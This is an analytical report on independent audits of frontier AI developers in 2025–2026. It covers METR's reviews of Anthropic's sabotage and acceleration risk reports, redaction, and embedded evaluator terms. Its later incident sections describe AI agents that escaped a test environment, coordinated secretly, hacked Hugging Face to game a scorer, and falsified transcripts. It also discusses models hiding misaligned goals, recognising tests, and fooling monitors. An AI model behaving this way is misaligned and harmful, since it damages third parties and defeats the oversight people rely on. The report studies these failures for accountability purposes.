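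| Speed of research, November 2026 | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Eleven weeks; internal data; about 15 interviews | About twice the earlier pace | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence | None; METR was measuring a source of risk |

In most of these cases, the reviewers endorsed some version of the claim that catastrophic loss is improbable, which goes further than the laws on auditing require. They could do so largely because they thought the models were not yet able to cause such harm. That argument weakens as models improve, and METR has accepted it with more reservations each time.

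### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report examined sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It covered nine paths, such as hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, then asked for more evidence in writing and in calls.

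METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions, since a model might respond by no longer writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error seems to have been unintentional. METR attributed it to miscommunication inside the company, and it might have gone unnoticed if an outsider had not asked.

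That check worked because Anthropic investigated. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models, and it said when it published the review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. It had permission to contact employees privately and compare their accounts with the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication. If one employee in five knew of something that contradicted those answers, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten interviews.

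Anthropic had cited auditing games, including the one with a hidden objective, as evidence that its own tests would catch a misaligned model. METR thought this evidence was weak because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. It also thought Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad aims without reasoning about it, in which case its written reasoning would reveal very little. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough for these gaps in the evidence to matter much.

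By March 2026, METR was reviewing the report on Opus 4.6, and it reached almost the same verdict. But in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was "uncertain" about whether the model was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, having mostly agreed with a similar claim about Opus 4. Its two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities, mainly a small survey of its own employees.

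METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Auditors don't have that evidence before a release. It is also weak, since by the earlier formula for clean records, a clean month alone gives only a 1 in 13 chance that the following year will be clean. METR had other grounds for confidence, but some of the paths it was considering, such as poisoned training data, might not produce a visible incident for a long time.

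Private correspondence with Anthropic reassured METR on some points and worried it on others. Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had checked those by hand, which substantially reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage that had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned any of this. The public version may also have differed from the text METR approved. METR (2026) reviewed drafts from 11 February and 3 March, and said only that it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second.

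METR's harshest review, in May, was of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

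METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic did not have good grounds for it. For an insurer, the finding about Anthropic's grounds is probably the better guide to the company's next report. METR also warned in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Six months later, METR reported that this was happening at Anthropic.

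Of the seven reviews, only SecureBio's is about people misusing a model. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of weapon, it accepted that the risk was low but with considerable uncertainty. Barnett and Thiergart's argument would predict this difference, since evaluators can test a model's help with a known agent much more directly than its help with one nobody has thought of.

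Anthropic had written that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. By October, METR agreed with that conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. 春夏冬 reports METR's view that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. METR did not believe Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, so a clean result from them should have changed METR's mind very little.

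One of METR's reasons was that Anthropic had measured its models' ability to hide misconduct with a benchmark that missed some tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models had since used those tactics in real incidents. Another was that one incident fitted a type of misalignment that the report had called unlikely. METR also had more direct evidence about the safeguards, because its staff had tested them. They spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three weeks in the autumn attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

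In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over twelve months, METR judged the risk to be "low", "very low", "very low" and then "low". These verdicts changed little, but over the same period METR became less sure that Anthropic would notice if the level of risk changed.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report starts from that company's argument, but METR built its own when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

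For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

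This result is unusual for an audit because METR reported that a hazardous condition plausibly existed at the time. The condition's limited severity was reassuring, but it again depended on what the models could not yet do.

METR had needed companies' approval to publish some earlier reports. It did not need approval for this one, but it made other concessions, including letting any company leave silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether only four companies joined or a fifth joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report is true.

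The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and to setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between them, which may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But an insurer wants to know which companies are riskier so that it can charge them different premiums.

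METR stands by its conclusions and says later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less warning of dangerous abilities and makes any audit outdated sooner.

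METR got more data for this study than for any of its earlier ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's account of its access, which covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, figures for computing power, staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. They were probably the best-informed people available, but relying on them meant that METR depended on the company it was auditing for analysis as well as data.

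METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range matters to an insurer who had planned yearly audits based on the old pace, because progress that used to take a year could now take anywhere from four to about nine months.

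The estimate draws on the index of benchmark scores behind the 1.9-fold speedup mentioned earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The index could exaggerate the change because it measures tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also understate future change if Anthropic automates more of its research.

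Anthropic had already published its own estimates. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer, unreleased models. All three figures fall within METR's interval, so METR's result did not show that Anthropic's published figures were false. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, which makes it a little less likely that their expectations biased the result.

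In a second review published the same day, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, and examined other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a fault that someone with only the public version could not have discovered.

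METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. If METR had stopped after a month, it might have published a different answer. This is a good reason to ask how an auditor's conclusions changed during an audit, as well as what it finally concluded.

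Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company measured up against its safety framework. Anthropic had apparently not published the analysis by late November.

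### What redaction hides from an insurer

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, describe its access, and disclose that its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR adds that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR therefore included a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss.

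After redactions like these, the auditor may know things that nobody relying on the audit can check. According to Infobae, METR admitted that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An insurer's own experts might have interpreted it differently, but they had no opportunity to examine it.

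A little arithmetic shows how much this can cost. Suppose METR's private evidence is 20 times as likely if AI has really sped up the research as if it hasn't. An insurer who trusts METR completely can treat its conclusion as equally strong evidence. Now suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that METR misjudged the material so badly that its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. The conclusion is then only

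(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 10

times as likely if the speedup is real. Better private evidence would barely help. Even if METR had proof, the insurer's figure could not rise above 19, because the 10% doubt about METR would remain. (The numbers are invented.) To get beyond that limit, the insurer has to see the evidence or find another auditor whose mistakes are unrelated to METR's.

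Redaction can also make a risk look smaller than it is. In its October review of the misalignment report, METR read non-public examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded. 春夏冬 reports that these examples convinced METR that two of the paths to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. If METR was right, an insurer who priced the risk from the public version would have charged too little.

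Redactions have not always been a serious problem. In the 2025 pilot, METR thought Anthropic's redactions were small and justified. The Opus 4.6 report had five, which had little influence on METR's conclusions. The change is partly due to the questions being studied. Reviewers can test whether a model can hide its reasoning without revealing how Anthropic trained it, but they can hardly explain why Anthropic's research is going faster without revealing that.

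Anthropic's reasons for the redactions also have some merit. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk that worried METR. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators said that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

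A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. Anthropic's argument about automated research relied on internal tests and surveys that the company only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, and that METR did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

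Outsiders could check the full report even if it isn't published. A public reinsurer could make cover conditional on its own experts reading the report under a confidentiality agreement. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see it too, and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Neither step would help the general public much, but the party paying for a catastrophe would have more than METR's reputation to rely on.

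### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the terms for Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

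| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk team has | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
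| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and, by default, model architecture | Information that OpenAI limits for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on an approved list |
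| Redaction | Anthropic cannot veto publication, but can require removals in defined categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| The evaluator's recourse | METR can publicly dispute redactions and state what access it had | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

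Anthropic's access terms are broader, and METR doesn't have to name in advance what it is looking for. The two companies differ less on redaction. Either can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, as Anthropic did in the acceleration study, and the insurer would then again have to decide how far to trust the evaluator.

Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they also work with its competitors and might accidentally disclose details. It says architecture usually has little relevance to risk and that it can approve exceptions. That may be too optimistic. In 2025, METR used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do especially large amounts of computation between one written token (roughly, a word) and the next. The answer depends partly on architecture, and the question matters in practice now that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design.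 An auditor who cannot ask it will have trouble judging how much reassurance to take from a chain of thought that shows nothing concerning.

The rules on talking to staff differ even more. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This reasonably protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact. But an employee who knows about a hidden problem, the person an auditor most needs to meet, may well stay silent if Apollo has to tell the company before they can talk properly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

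Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The first three depend partly on the fourth, because monitors cannot count attempts they miss. Confirming all four would provide some evidence about how the selected models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch attempts at subversion, but none about theft of the weights or misuse by customers.

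The other three agreements are narrower still. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's agreement looks a lot like contract work. The work is useful, but an insurer shouldn't count it as a fourth independent audit.

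Critics focused on how far these terms fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

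OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. This argument has some merit, because a team with four months and four defined claims may make more progress on those claims than a team free to look anywhere in the company. But the team with defined claims is much less likely to find a problem those claims don't cover.

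In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticizes the size of Anthropic's arrangement: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. With employee-level access, the six evaluators also receive as many documents as an employee would, and they have their own evaluations to design. Krell would treat their results as those of a pilot.

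Independence is a problem at both companies, since each chooses its own evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it probably doesn't depend on any developer's goodwill for money, though it does for access. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay them. Neither source of money exists yet, so Anthropic is paying directly for evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture.

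Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and not all of them get METR's terms. CNA reports that SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrowly scoped work and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The statement "independent evaluators reviewed the model" could therefore describe a review by six people with company laptops or one by an outside group whose report the company could block, so anyone relying on the statement should ask which kind of review took place.

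Nobody yet knows whether deeper access produces better findings. METR's reviews of October and November 2026 began under older terms, and by late November METR had listed no assessment under the new ones. Apollo had not announced when its four months would begin, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

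## Incidents of 2026: what earlier checks had missed

After an incident, investigators can check whether anyone had examined the condition that made it possible. Five cases from 2026 allow this, though the available detail varies widely. In each case, AI agents exceeded limits people had set, and in the best documented one they broke into another company's systems.

### The breach of Hugging Face

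On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws in a closed environment, with the filters against hacking switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents got out through the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's production systems, partly by using passwords they had found on the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says they downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

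METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping that material there would show how the scorer worked so that they could get round this check. As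 far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept its description of the breach as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Although the damage was unusual, none of those three conditions was unusual by July. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, impossible tasks had entered ordinary training by accident, and OpenAI had made the model persistent on purpose.

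### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up parts of the problem several times before the breach.

| Date | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
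| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files |

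Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own. OpenAI made the connection only by comparing information with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

On 5 July, staff dealt competently with the flaw itself by taking the service offline, closing the flaw and telling the software's maker. But the agents still had impossible tasks and a habit of looking for a way out, and they reached the internet by another route within about a day of the restart. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood why the message board mattered.

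An audit of whether staff followed OpenAI's procedures might not have helped. After the breach, OpenAI began writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop an evaluation. If no such rule yet covered the alert of 27 June, an auditor could have found that the on-call staff followed the process when they let the run continue.

### What earlier checks had covered

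Before the breach, METR had warned in its review of four companies, including OpenAI, that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. KQED reports that Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". But METR's warning covered the four companies in general terms, so OpenAI's staff could not have learned from it that the weak point was a package service, or that an alert about it should stop an evaluation.

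METR had also assessed Sol in June, and had been somewhat reassured because OpenAI was catching overt misconduct. The breach was fairly direct evidence against that reasoning. The agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about cheating and attacking Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI acted on this in time, because the company had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring mostly on its staff's use of coding agents, and much less on training runs and evaluations.

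Checks on the public product would have been even more reassuring. OpenAI has since repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it gives customers, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that the system it offers customers for reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run it tried. These are OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, on behaviour it already knew about. If they are right, an auditor could have examined the product, reported accurately that its safeguards worked, and missed the breach. That would be an ordinary abstraction error, because the model that did most of the damage was not a product.

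### The outside investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR investigate, along with one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 in computing credit.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

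The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used.

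METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the board between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 had joined within hours of the first message. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack on Hugging Face gained momentum, over 90% joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

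Perhaps the most worrying finding for auditors is that many agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contain disguised actions. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The models under examination had started to forge records, for reasons unrelated to hiding from people. Auditors who sample transfer logs or transcripts usually assume that a person would have to do this.

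The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught several mistakes in Sol's work and expects that others remain. In one case Sol summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but isn't confident it would have noticed.

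OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later visits brought nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, and METR substantially revised its report each time. If the work had ended after the first visit as planned, METR would have published a less detailed report based on a sample that OpenAI had selected.

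The terms left a lot unexamined:

- the agents' behaviour in training since May, and how they had learned it
- their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems
- how well the safeguards had worked
- how OpenAI had responded, and whether its planned repairs were adequate
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

An insurer would want to know most of these things. The investigation gives good evidence about what the agents did between 8 and 13 July and why. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence on whether staff followed the process and whether the safeguards worked, and the only source for nearly everything in the table of warning signs above. METR did not see that account before publication.

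According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. METR got most of the transcripts and the conversations with staff. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access that American air-crash investigators get. METR, by contrast, praised OpenAI's openness. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

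### Other agents, other tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so at least one problem may have gone unrecognised for months. METR had by then reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but those reviews were about sabotage and automated research, not whether the company's tests were sealed off from real systems.

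Outside testers had the same trouble. In 10 of AISI's 122 cyber runs, agents acted on the live internet without permission. Google's Gemini and Meta's models were involved in incidents during tests run by Irregular, which tests AI systems for security risks. In both cases, the models misbehaved in environments run by the people a developer or government might hire to check them.

The incident that took longest to discover was in Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government in September. Goyal and colleagues describe the intruders only as autonomous OpenAI agents, so it is unclear whether they came from training, testing or something else.

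Four of the five cases arose in tests: one in OpenAI's, one in Anthropic's, and two in outside testers'. The setting of the fifth is less clear. None is known to have begun with a customer using a released product, which is the situation a standard pre-release audit would examine. Some of the models were sold to the public, but only with their safeguards on.

Misconduct is both more likely and easier to find in tests than in products, because testers deliberately remove safeguards, set tasks that involve hacking and keep full transcripts. A customer whose agent gets into somebody else's server may never check what it did. The count of incidents therefore doesn't show that products are safer than tests, but it does show that an audit has to include the test environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the laboratories can no longer guarantee that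 agents will stay inside that environment. An insurer that demands more hacking tests before it will cover a developer also creates more chances for agents to escape, so the policy should probably say who is liable when an outside tester's run causes damage.

### Problems caught in time

In at least one case, testing seems to have caught a problem before release. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI, rather than an outside auditor, found the problem.

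Cases like this, in which a test stops a bad release, are easy to undercount because no one is harmed and the company often doesn't announce them. When a test misses a problem, newspapers may report what happened. A list of incidents therefore makes testing look worse than it is, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Shelving a model's release also prevents only the harm that the release would cause, and the research model that broke into Hugging Face was never scheduled for release.

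### What the incidents cannot show

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and nothing published suggests losses near SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The incidents show that agents can escape and attack real companies, but not how often such attacks would cause very large losses. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get a test score, and many stopped pursuing the attack once it no longer yielded clues about the scorer. Agents with another aim might have gone further or stopped sooner, but METR's terms did not let it explore this.

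The number of incidents is also uncertain, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. A small clinic might have noticed nothing, and OpenAI would then have had no announcement to compare with its own alerts.

If victims and developers each kept a list, an insurer could estimate how many incidents both had missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If victims report *v* incidents, developers find *d* in their logs, and *b* appear on both lists, the total is about

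*v* × *d* / *b*

Suppose victims report 6 incidents, developers find 10, and 3 are on both lists (the numbers are invented). The estimated total is about 6 × 10 / 3 = 20. The lists contain 13 different incidents, so both groups have missed about 7. This method assumes the lists are independent. In practice, incidents that are easy to notice are more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's announcement also helped the developer find its own part in the attack.

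Neither list exists in public, and the law does little to create one. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face was none of these, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach fell below the law's threshold. Goyal and colleagues add that, where the definition depends on a model's risky behaviour, it counts only behaviour outside an evaluation. Most of the year's known incidents happened during evaluations, where the duty to report is therefore weakest.

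Lawmakers had made some of these choices deliberately. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, and the state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries instead. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach.

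European law goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this duty covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did disclose to the AI Office, but that it may not cover future incidents. Victims also have duties under data protection law, and Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that these apply whether or not the attacker is human. But a victim often can't tell whose model attacked it, as Hugging Face couldn't, and the developer that could tell may have no duty to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the rules on sharing information need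 to improve.

### Near misses as the best evidence available

There is a good case for taking these incidents more seriously than any test, because they happened on real networks, to companies that had not agreed to take part. Nobody can dismiss the results as the behaviour of a model that suspected it was in a simulation. The incidents also revealed facts that evaluations had missed. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during the training that produced the research model. It had unknowingly rewarded the model for some of this behaviour.

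OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of frontier models during reinforcement learning and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and they are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the rule of thumb was nearly the opposite. OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53. When METR rejected much of Anthropic's argument about misaligned models in October, it relied partly on what models had done in real incidents.

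Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the breach proves voluntary risk management has failed, and he blames OpenAI for switching its safeguards off. That blame seems unfair, since nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with the filters on. OpenAI's error was to rely on a closed environment that agents had already escaped. Branch's broader point about voluntary risk management is harder to answer, because OpenAI itself decided to make every improvement listed above and could reverse any of them.

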